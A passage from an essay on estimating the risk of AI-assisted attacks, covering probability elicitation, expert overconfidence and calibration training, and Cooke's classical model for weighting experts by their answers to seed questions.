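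The painted wheel in the Open Group's standard works on the same principle. Suppose a manager would rather bet on B than on a wheel with a 0.1% chance of winning, but would rather spin a wheel with a 0.2% chance. For this manager, p lies between 0.1% and 0.2%. The method also assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not B happens. That is doubtful if B is a large enough catastrophe, because $1,000 might be of little use afterward, and the manager's bets would then understate p.

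Savage's theorem assumes complete and consistent preferences, but a real company has made perhaps a few dozen funding decisions, some of which probably conflict. Defenders can say that managers ought to be consistent. That may be good advice, but it doesn't show that managers already have a precise probability in mind and are refusing to reveal it.

Some thoughtful people also make choices that no single probability fits. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies they think red is more probable. But many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins in both bets, so this implies they think black is more probable than red.

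Both preferences make sense for someone who uses a set of probabilities instead of one. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case prefers red to black, because red has a one-third chance of winning and black might have none. The same person prefers "black or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance, to "red or yellow", which might have only one third. Savage's followers regard these choices as a mistake, but even if they are, nobody can infer a single probability from them.

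Managers could treat B the same way. Suppose they think its yearly probability might be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%. Its average loss is then between $50,000 and $50 million, a range that includes A's $2 million. If they go by the worst case, they will fund B first even though they believe only that p might be at least 0.04%.

Other managers might not begin with expected losses. A law, or a promise to the people living nearby, could oblige the company to guard against B whatever the expected loss. A precautionary rule could require it to act whenever a harm would be grave and irreversible and nobody can show that it won't happen. Neither approach needs a figure such as 0.04%, but both need some view of likelihood, because a company can't guard against every imaginable disaster and has to decide which ones to take seriously. Using sets of probabilities also requires such a view. If managers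 allowed any probability up to 100% for every imaginable disaster, the worst-case rule would rank disasters by size alone.

Kent accepted a practical version of this limit. He wanted odds wherever the evidence supported them, but he admitted that on some important matters an analyst can say only that an event is neither certain nor impossible. He reserved the word "possible" for those cases, hoping that readers would make contingency plans, though someone would still have to decide how much to spend on them.

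### Stirling's case for several answers

In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues more broadly that expert advisers too often reduce incomplete knowledge to one definitive answer, partly because politicians find such answers convenient. A single loss curve presents every situation as risk, but Stirling uses that word only where people have good grounds for their probabilities and broadly agree about the possible outcomes. If the outcomes are clear but the probabilities aren't, he calls the situation uncertainty. If people disagree about which outcomes matter or how to compare them, he calls it ambiguity. If they have no firm basis for either the probabilities or the outcomes, he calls it ignorance.

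Ambiguity about whose losses count can change a ranking even when everyone accepts the same probability. The running example counts the damage to every victim of the AI-assisted attack, which gives an average loss of about $13 million a year and ranks the attack well ahead of A. If the AI company bore only a twentieth of the damage, its own average loss would be about $670,000 a year, and A would rank first. More research on criminals would not settle whose losses ought to count.

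Stirling recommends plural and conditional advice, meaning several answers, each given with the assumptions and values that lead to it. He points out that the results of published comparisons of ways to generate electricity differ so widely that a selective reader could find support for almost any ranking.

Defenders answer that nobody can criticize an assumption that stays hidden. A committee that colors a cell red may never record whose losses its members considered, and they may have considered different ones. An analyst who writes down a dollar range has to make a choice that others can see and dispute. This is a good answer to people who reject all explicit estimates, but Stirling isn't one of them, since conditional advice also requires advisers to state their assumptions.

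The two sides differ more over what to do with the resulting answers. Many modelers would combine them into one curve, which is reasonable when the answers are competing estimates of the same quantity, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. It makes much less sense when the answers concern different quantities, because an average of the company's losses and society's doesn't measure anything either cares about. In that case, Stirling's advice to present the answers separately seems right, and an analyst can follow it by drawing two curves.

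The main reply shows that people who rank risks can hardly avoid judging how likely they are, and that writing the judgment down usually helps, but not that they need a loss curve. To choose between A and B, the managers need to judge only whether p is above or below 0.04%. To draw a curve, they would have to assign a probability to every size of loss, including sizes on which their expert had no opinion.

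## Expert ranges that are too narrow, and what training changes

Even inside the expert's range, the curve is right only if the loss has a 90% chance of falling within that range. One attack can't test this, because a loss should fall outside $10 million to $1 billion one time in ten. Researchers instead ask a person for ranges on many quantities whose true values they can look up, then calculate the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. For 90% intervals, a hit rate far below 90% shows overconfidence.

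A ten-question quiz reliably catches only severe overconfidence. If a person's 90% intervals contain the true value half the time, the chance of scoring 9 or 10, and so passing as calibrated, is about 1%. If they contain it 75% of the time, the chance is about 24%.

### How often the ranges miss

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982) describes experiments that researchers had cited from an unpublished draft since 1969. Harvard Business School students estimated quantities such as the proportion of their fellow students who preferred bourbon to Scotch. For each quantity, they gave a middle value, a middle range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value, and two extremes. Some students set the extremes so that the true value would have a 1% chance of falling beyond each one. It should have fallen outside the extremes 2% of the time,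 but it did so 46% of the time. Others set the extremes for a 0.1% chance on each side, and the true value fell outside them 40% of the time instead of 0.2%.

This is a problem for anyone who wants expert estimates of catastrophes, because when the students had to judge a chance ten times smaller, their ranges missed the true value almost as often.

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, reviewed the research up to 1980 and found that nearly everyone's ranges were too narrow. Across the experiments, 20% to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%, according to a 1981 report version of the review. Seeing past data did not necessarily help. In a 1973 experiment, 31 people estimated quantities such as a future consumer price index after seeing years of past figures, and their 98% intervals missed 42% of the time. For 11 of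 the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past values as their range.

Later work has mostly agreed. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) call excessive certainty about one's beliefs "overprecision" and report that people's 90% intervals contain the answer less than half the time. Pure chance is an exception, since people asked how the results of 500 plays of a gamble would be distributed gave answers that were too spread out. The ranges are too narrow when people estimate a fact they don't know, as experts on AI misuse do.

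Trivia questions might understate how well people estimate in their own field. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested this by asking 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions concerned the technology industry and half concerned the university, so each group had expertise in only one half. On questions about percentages, people's intervals contained the true value 44% of the time in their own field and 41% outside it. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%.

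People's ranges were better centered on the truth in their own field, but on the percentage questions they were also narrower, which offset most of the gain. Another 136 students, asked to predict these results, expected experts' ranges to contain the true value about 75% of the time. Someone reading a loss curve may well overestimate experts' ranges in the same way.

The following results for other professionals come from the reviews by McKenzie and colleagues and by Lichtenstein and colleagues.

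| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, petroleum and money managers | 90% or 95% | Typically 40% to 60% |
| Currency forecasters, up to a week ahead | 90% | Between 40% and 56% |
| Auditors, on account balances | 98% | 93% |
| Weather forecasters, on the next day's high temperature (two experiments) | 75% | 73% and 79% |

The experimenters trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers. The weather forecasters predict the same quantity every day and learn the result the next day, which may be why they do so well, though the reviewers could not rule out other causes. Feedback alone isn't always enough. One expert predicted attendance at 175 movie showings over more than a year and learned the result each time, which is far more feedback than an expert on AI-assisted attacks gets, but improved only in the first few days.

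### Why people give narrow ranges

Ranges may be too narrow because people recall too few cases. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman propose that people recall a few similar cases and treat their spread as the spread of all cases. A few cases usually leave out the extremes. If losses followed a bell curve, and an expert remembered four at random and took their spread at face value, the resulting 90% interval would contain the next loss only about 71% of the time. For a new kind of attack, the expert has to rely on cases from other kinds, and the worst cases may have no precedent.

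People also want their answers to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which misses the price, over one of $200,000 to $800,000, which includes it but is almost useless to a buyer. An expert paid to advise a company has a similar reason to keep the range narrow.

Random error in the width of the ranges could cause some of the shortfall. A person who makes some ranges too wide and others too narrow loses more hits on the narrow ones than they gain on the wide ones. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that this explained only part of the shortfall. The ranges were also systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

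*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% intervals, then estimated that far fewer than 90% of them, such as 50%, would contain the truth. This suggests that people find it hard to judge how wide a 90% interval should be, and that asking for the interval in a better way might help.

### Questions that produce wider ranges

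Soll and Klayman found that people's ranges contained the right answer more often when they were asked for each limit separately. People who gave an 80% interval in one step captured the answer 39% of the time. People who instead named one value they were 90% sure the answer was above, and another they were 90% sure it was below, captured it 57% of the time, although the two requests mean the same thing. The order of questions can matter too. In a 1975 experiment, people's 98% intervals missed the answer 8% of the time if they gave the middle of their distribution first, and 16% of the time if they began with the extremes.

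*More-Or-Less Elicitation* tests a computerized method in which people make a series of choices between values, and the program keeps the range those choices have not ruled out. In four experiments, this method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that ask for values directly. Early results were also promising for having people spread probability over every possible outcome, but in later experiments with forecasts of sports games, this usually made people more overconfident. Combining several people's ranges is a simpler remedy, and *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* reports that it works.

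The format most relevant to AI risk has four steps. An expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest, and a best guess, and then says how likely the range is to contain the truth, instead of aiming for a set level such as 90%. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested this format on 45 epidemiologists and public health experts predicting disease rates and 34 ecologists and biologists predicting populations of marine invertebrates. After the researchers converted the answers to 80% intervals, about 68% of the intervals contained the true value. That is still overconfident, but much better than most earlier results, and the experts were working in their own fields. The advantage over a three-step question without the confidence rating was moderate and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that only just excluded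 zero.

This question is part of the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol in the risk models of SaferAI, an AI safety organization, with experts giving a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input.

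Converting ranges to a common confidence level requires a choice of method that can affect the result as much as the expert's answer does. Suppose an expert is 60% confident that the attack's damage would be between $20 million and $500 million, with a best guess of $100 million. To get a 90% range, a common rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by the ratio of the confidence levels, 90/60 or 1.5. In dollars, that puts the lower limit at minus $20 million, which is impossible for a loss. On a logarithmic scale, the same rule gives about $9 million to $1.1 billion. An analyst who instead assumes a lognormal distribution gets about $4 million to $2.3 billion, and nothing in the expert's answer favors one of these last two ranges over the other.

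### What a narrow range does to the curve

In the running example, suppose that the expert's 90% interval is really a 50% interval, as typical hit rates suggest. The limits of a 50% interval lie 1.35 standard deviations apart instead of 3.29, so

sigma = (ln U − ln L) / 1.35 = 4.61 / 1.35 = 3.41

The median loss is still $100 million, and the yearly chance of an attack is still 5%. The table also includes a milder case, in which the range really has a 70% chance of containing the loss.

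| | Range is really 90% | Range is really 70% | Range is really 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 1.40 | 2.22 | 3.41 |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $100 million | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | 0.25% | 0.75% | 1.25% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion | 0.0025% | 0.10% | 0.44% |
| Average yearly loss | $13 million | $59 million | $1.7 billion |

Overconfidence hardly affects the middle of the curve, but it can largely determine the tail. The chance of a loss above $1 billion rises fivefold from the first column to the last, and the chance of one above $10 billion rises almost 180-fold. Even in the 70% case, which would be a good result for most professionals, the chance of a loss above $10 billion rises about 38-fold.

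The last column is not a reliable correction. About three quarters of its $1.7 billion average comes from losses above $1 trillion, which the expert never considered. They are in the model only because a wide lognormal has an enormous tail. The calculation also assumes that the range has the right center. Ranges often miss because they are too high or too low overall, and widening one that is already too high would exaggerate the large losses further. The psychologist Jon Baron, replying to a proposal for widening ranges by formula in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), said that no mathematical method would fix the problem consistently, though some psychological ones might help a lot.

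### Calibration training

Hubbard's answer is to train experts before asking them for estimates. In the sessions his books describe, trainees start with a general-knowledge quiz. They usually give 90% intervals for ten questions, then judge some statements true or false and say how confident they are in each answer. When they check their results, most find that far fewer than nine of their ten intervals contain the true value. The instructor then teaches them to compare each range with a bet on the painted wheel, list reasons the range might be wrong, treat each limit as a separate question, and start with an absurdly wide range and cut only the values that seem implausible. Trainees then take more quizzes and see their score after each one.

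Hubbard reports that most people become calibrated, or close to it, after about half a day of training. His results come from his own courses and quizzes, and he sells the training, so they deserve some weight, but less than independent trials.

The bet on the wheel can't correct an expert whose beliefs are themselves too certain. In a 1974 experiment, researchers urged 37 graduate students to check that their middle ranges held half the probability. Most students who then changed a range made it narrower, and their hit rate was only 25%.

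Feedback on actual results works better. After ten questions, Alpert and Raiffa showed students how badly they had done and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" On the next ten questions, the hit rate for 50% intervals in their two main training groups rose from 33% to 44%, and the miss rate for 98% intervals fell from 39% to 23%. The 50% intervals were then close to their target, but the 98% intervals still missed more than ten times as often as the 2% they should have. Longer training by other researchers had mixed results. In one experiment, four sessions reduced misses from 39% to 12%. In another, misses remained at 20% or more after five or six sessions, and offering course credit for good answers made no difference.

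Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training. Nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. This supports Hubbard's claim that a short course can be enough. But his courses also teach ranges, while these trainees practiced only choosing between two answers and giving a probability for their choice.

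### Whether the skill carries over

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested their trainees on other kinds of probability questions. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In an older experiment with more encouraging results, eight people spent four days getting feedback on their judgments of colored dots, general statements and weights lifted blindfolded. On the fifth day, they judged the meanings of word pairs and were better calibrated than eight people who had received no feedback. Both experiments were small, and neither involved professional forecasts.

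Hubbard describes a test closer to real work in *How to Measure Anything*. In 1997 he trained 16 analysts at a technology research firm, then asked them and 16 of the firm's clients for probabilities on 20 industry events due within about five months. The analysts were well calibrated and the clients were overconfident. But the training was not randomly assigned, and the analysts might have done better without it because they studied the industry for a living.

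The Good Judgment Project did assign training at random. Its lesson, which took less than an hour, taught people to look for similar past cases, average several sources and consider more than one possible future. In each of the tournament's four years, trained forecasters had errors 6% to 11% lower than untrained forecasters. They made their forecasts over many months, so some benefit evidently lasted. But errors were measured with the Brier score, which also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, so the gain wasn't purely in calibration. The forecasts were also probabilities for events, and a loss curve needs ranges for amounts as well.

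These trials give little reason to expect better estimates for events with a probability of 1% or less, because feedback is too rare. Suppose a trainee gives 50 unrelated events a 1% chance each. If that is right, there is a 61% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is 2%, there is still a 36% chance that none happens. After 50 answers, the trainee would have little basis for choosing between 1% and 2%, let alone for an estimate of 0.0025%.

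A trainee might not have reason to expect good calibration on such events. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that someone who gets no feedback on a set of similar events should expect to be well calibrated on them only if they consider the events independent. An expert who thinks the yearly chance of an attack is either 1% or 9% might honestly estimate 5%. But if the same unknown fact governs a hundred such cases, this expert expects attacks in about 1% or about 9% of them, never 5%. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

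A good quiz score can also be misleading. A trainee could get nine hits out of ten by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, and an examiner who counted only hits would call the result perfect. The examiner could catch this by also checking the widths or by using a scoring rule that penalizes wide ranges. Analysts can also use such rules to decide how much weight to give each expert.

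### What a trained expert's range can claim

Training is cheap, and an analyst who relies on expert ranges should probably use it, along with a better question format. Afterward, the analyst can reasonably claim that the expert understands what a 90% interval is and has given ranges of about the right width on questions with known answers. The $1 billion limit is then less likely to result from an accident of wording or a wish to sound precise. But the expert's results on those questions are much weaker evidence that 95% of AI-assisted attacks would cost less than $1 billion, and they are no evidence about losses above $10 billion.

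This difference could change a decision about a safeguard that costs $25 million a year. On the original curve, the safeguard is too expensive even if it would prevent the attack entirely. With the same lognormal model, it starts to pay for itself once the range's true chance of containing the loss falls below about 80%. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer only 80% of the time. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this, and at most a 5% chance of failing a calibrated expert, would need roughly 70 questions. That many questions about rivers and populations are easy to write, but there have been too few catastrophic AI-assisted attacks to build such a test about them.

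## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Questions with known answers can also help an analyst combine estimates from experts who disagree. Averaging the estimates is the simplest method, but it gives an expert whose ranges usually miss the true value as much weight as one whose ranges are reliable. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. Analysts have since used his method, called the classical model, to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

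Cooke calls the test questions seed questions. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi give an example in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), taken from a 48-expert study of food poisoning: of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016, how many contained Salmonella? The answer was 200.

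### From answers to weights

For each seed question, an expert gives three values. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N questions, the analyst works out the share s of true answers that fell into each bin and adds up over the four bins:

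T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

An empty bin adds nothing to T. T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

A second score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that includes every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. With r for the share of this background range that each bin covers, the information score is the average over all questions of

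Σ p ln(p / r)

Suppose a bold expert and a cautious expert answer the same ten questions, each with a background range of 0 to 100. The bold expert always answers 40, 50 and 60, and the cautious expert always answers 20, 50 and 80. Three of the true answers are between 20 and 40, two are between 40 and 50, two are between 50 and 60, and three are between 60 and 80.

| | Bold expert | Cautious expert |
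|---|---|---|
| Shares in the four bins | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| T | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| Calibration score | 0.0018 | 0.55 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Product | 0.0021 | 0.12 |

The bold expert's 90% intervals contained the correct answer to four out of ten questions, which is a common result among professionals. On calibration alone, the cautious expert gets about 300 times the bold expert's weight. The bold expert's narrower ranges reduce that ratio by a factor of five, to about 60.

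An expert's weight is proportional to this product if their calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Analysts usually try many cut-offs, score each resulting forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the best score.

It matters that the analyst averages probabilities rather than the limits of the ranges. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that forecasts combined by averaging limits failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

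In the running example, suppose the cautious expert estimates the loss from an AI-assisted attack at $10 million to $1 billion, and the bold expert estimates it at $50 million to $200 million. Both accept the 5% yearly chance of an attack, and the analyst fits a lognormal to each range. The bold expert's curve gives almost no chance of a loss above $1 billion. With equal weights, the yearly chance of such a loss is 0.125%. With weights of 60 to 1 in favor of the cautious expert, it is about 0.25%. If the panel had nine bold experts and one cautious one, equal weights would give 0.025%, while a cut-off that excluded the bold experts would still give 0.25%.

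The calibration score measures how strong the evidence against an expert is, not how large the expert's errors are, so the huge ratios between weights should be read with care. If both experts had answered twenty questions with the same shares, the ratio of their calibration scores would have been about 175,000 instead of 300, although the bold expert would have been no more overconfident. With few questions, a single answer can also change the score a lot. If one of the bold expert's high misses had landed inside the range, that expert's calibration score would have risen nearly eightfold, to 0.014.

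### Whether weighting beats a simple average

In early tests, the combination with Cooke's weights scored higher than the equally weighted one in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these tests used the method's own scoring formula and scored each combination on the same questions that had set the weights. Reusing the questions favors Cooke's method, because it gives more weight to the experts who did best on them.

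In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, proposed leaving out one seed question, setting the weights with the others, and then checking the forecast for the question left out. According to Colson and Cooke, he tried this on 14 studies, which he had not chosen at random, and performance weights did better in nine of them. Luck could easily explain that result. Lin and Cheng later applied the test to more studies. Performance weights did significantly better in their first analysis, of 28 studies, but there was no significant difference in their second, of 40.

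Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast becomes 68% for heads, and only 32% for the tail it is supposed to predict. This is a fair complaint about the test, but the example also shows how easily one observation can change the weights, which is a concern when a study has only ten questions.

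Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) avoided relying on single questions by trying every possible division of the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke later corrected some errors in the code and applied it to 33 newer studies. They concentrated on divisions with about 80% of the questions in the training set, so in a study with ten questions, eight determined the weights and two tested them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Their combined score (calibration times information) was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, but the ratio ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, where performance weights did better in 42 and the typical ratio was 1.63.

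Cooke co-wrote both of these later papers, but the data are public, and 42 wins out of 49 would be very unlikely if weighting made no difference. The source of the gain is a harder issue for catastrophic risk. On the test questions, performance weights were slightly worse than equal weights on calibration, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. They did better overall because their information scores were much higher. Cooke and colleagues say that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% intervals.

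They consider the loss of calibration modest, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But a test on two questions could miss a larger loss. If a combination's 90% intervals contained the truth only 70% of the time, they would still contain both answers in about half of such tests. Someone deciding how much flour to order might accept a slightly less reliable range that is half as wide, but someone worried about losses above $1 billion has more reason to hesitate, because narrow ranges make a loss curve understate its tail.

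Most of the improvement in the 49 studies came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their whole distributions, before any weighting by performance. When analysts simply averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as with the middle of the equally weighted distribution and 1.65 times as large as with the middle of the performance-weighted one. Performance weighting therefore reduced the remaining error by about an eighth. Likewise, on the beef question, the average of the 48 middle values was 533, while both combined distributions had middles close to 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that errors in experts' single-figure forecasts seem to be very fat-tailed, in which case averaging more forecasts may not bring the result closer to any stable value.

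### Whether the differences between experts are real

A more basic objection is that differences in experts' scores might be due to luck. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. A reply defending the classical model, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

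Cooke and colleagues later tested the luck explanation by shuffling the experts' answers. For each seed question in a study, they randomly reassigned the answers to a panel of imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel should resemble the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that luck might be enough to explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

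This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across one set of seed questions. It is weaker evidence about the questions the panel was convened to answer, because analysts seldom learn those answers. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the gains might not extend beyond the seed questions if the differences between experts arise from something peculiar to those questions. They also acknowledge that their cross-validation supports the method in general and not the weights in any particular study. In one study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions the analyst left out.

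### Seed questions with a common cause

The calibration formula assumes that missing one seed question doesn't change an expert's chance of missing another, which is often untrue. For example, a panel on political violence had 21 seed questions, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions of the world. If violence surged everywhere that year, even a well-calibrated expert could have been too low on all eight, and the formula would count these as separate mistakes even though they had the same cause.

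Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated how often a perfectly calibrated expert gets a low calibration score when the seed questions are dependent. Such an expert should score below 0.05 about 5% of the time. With fairly strong dependence, this happened 18% to 25% of the time with 20 questions and up to 68% with 100. Adding questions increased the error rate because it added apparent evidence much faster than real evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones. Clemen thought the method probably needed more than ten seed questions, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

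In the panel on political violence, Calleo estimated that the 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who had answered every question scored below 0.001, and the standard method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. That expert still had 85% after a correction for dependence between the questions. Such concentration is common. In Calleo's simulations, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts out of eight once the analyst had chosen the best-scoring cut-off.

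The corrected calibration score produced forecasts about as good as the original score's, or slightly worse. Calleo tested the weights on 40 new questions in each of 400 simulated panels, using a measure of error that rewards both accuracy and narrowness. Without a cut-off, Cooke's original weights reduced the error by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the best-scoring cut-off, the result ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. Dependence makes the original score penalize every expert too heavily, but it penalizes the truly miscalibrated experts most, so this does little harm to the forecast.

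Calleo simulated these experts and drew the new questions from the same kind of process as the seed questions, so the simulations assume that skill on one set carries over to the other. Still, the results suggest that an analyst should be wary of the optimized cut-off. Colson and Cooke found that it improved the scores considerably, but they used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

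### Which questions bear on an AI catastrophe

Nobody has a set of AI catastrophes to write seed questions about, so an analyst has to use something related, such as data on past incidents. The analyst could ask how many AI-assisted frauds the police in each of ten countries recorded last year, or how much the largest cyberattacks of a recent quarter cost. These questions cover the frequency and size of real losses, which the analyst needs for a loss curve. But the counts depend on which victims come forward and whether investigators notice that AI was involved, so the questions may partly test an expert's knowledge of police records. As with the questions about terrorism by region, a single cause, such as a new criminal tool, could also raise the figures in all ten countries at once.

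Benchmark results, the scores that AI models get on standard tests, are exact and plentiful, and new ones appear often. Experts could give ranges for the scores of an unreleased model. This would test how well they judge what models can do, which is one input to the chance of an attack. It would barely test their judgment of how many criminals want to try an attack or how much damage they would cause. Shared causes are a problem here too, because one unexpectedly good model can score above everyone's ranges on many benchmarks. If the correlations were all at least 0.5, Calleo's formula implies that even a hundred benchmarks would be worth no more than about seven independent questions.

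The nearest existing test used language models as the experts and used benchmarks differently. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, asked seven models for probabilities on multiple-choice questions and weighted the models by their answers to a fifth of the questions in each subject. On the harder of two benchmarks, the weighted panel got 87.8% of the remaining questions right, compared with 83.8% for the equally weighted panel and 88.0% for the best single model. Zheng and Zhang used a different scoring rule from Cooke's, and their seed questions came from the same subjects as the rest. The experiment supports weighting when experts differ a lot in quality, but it doesn't show that skill at exam questions carries over to anything else.

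Short-run forecasts are closer to the task itself. An analyst could ask for ranges on the number of serious software flaws that researchers will publish next quarter, or on the ransom payments that companies will report, and then wait for the results. No expert can look up the answers beforehand. But a few months of ordinary events mostly test whether an expert knows the usual levels and how much they fluctuate. A catastrophe would depart from those levels, and an expert who expects every quarter to resemble the last could still do very well on the test.

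Cooke and colleagues suggest another way to find seed questions. The analyst describes the unknown quantity as the result of an experiment that would be possible in principle, then looks for unpublished results from similar experiments. For AI misuse, these might include a company's measurements of how often its model refuses harmful requests, or a trial of uplift, meaning how much more attackers achieve with AI than without it. These seem the most promising candidates because they concern the same mechanisms as the attack in the running example. But an outside analyst would need the company's cooperation, and someone without access would have to vouch for the answers.

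Each of these sources tests only some of the inputs. A specialist in language models might earn a high weight on questions about benchmarks and refusals, then dominate the estimate of the damage, even though an insurer probably knows more about that. An analyst can reduce this problem with separate seed questions and weights for each input, but this requires more questions, and experts have limited time.

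### The objection that skill may not carry over

Even a perfect set of seed questions about ordinary attacks would not test how well experts judge the largest losses. The calibration score depends only on which bin each true answer falls into. Suppose two experts give the same three values for a loss, including a 5% chance that it exceeds $1 billion, but one thinks it could then hardly exceed $2 billion and the other thinks it could reach $1 trillion. They get the same scores and the same weight.

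The standard version of the model goes further and removes the disagreement. It spreads the top 5% of an expert's probability between the 95% value and the end of the background range, which stops a little beyond the highest value any expert gave. If the panel's values run from $10 million to $1 billion, the range ends at about $1.1 billion, or $1.6 billion on a logarithmic scale, and the chance of a loss above $10 billion is zero. An analyst can replace this convention with a lognormal, but then the 0.0025% in the original table again comes from the lognormal, not from the seed questions.

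The objection about transfer is very strong for the far tail but weaker for the middle of the curve, because an expert who gives narrow ranges for last quarter's cyber losses will quite possibly do the same for next year's. The evidence that training carries over only modestly between tasks is a reason for caution here, though it concerns newly learned improvements rather than long-standing habits. No published study has compared experts' scores on AI seed questions with their later record on serious AI incidents, and such a study would take years.

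### A public reason to discount some experts

A bad score is therefore more useful than a good one. Giving ranges that contain the true answer to nine out of ten questions about software flaws does not show that an expert can estimate catastrophes. But if an expert's ranges contain only four of the ten answers, the analyst has a specific reason to doubt that expert's narrow range for the loss from an AI-assisted attack, unless the same surprise made the rest of the panel miss too.

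Test questions should often give an analyst reasons to discount an expert. About three quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data failed the calibration test at the 5% level, even though they had been chosen for their credentials. In the magazine Resources, Cooke writes that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Without a test, an analyst who wants to discount an expert has to rely on reputation or on a feeling that the answer is wrong. Equal weights, which SaferAI uses for its panel, remove the need to decide whom to discount, but they give experts whose ranges repeatedly miss the true value as much influence as everyone else.

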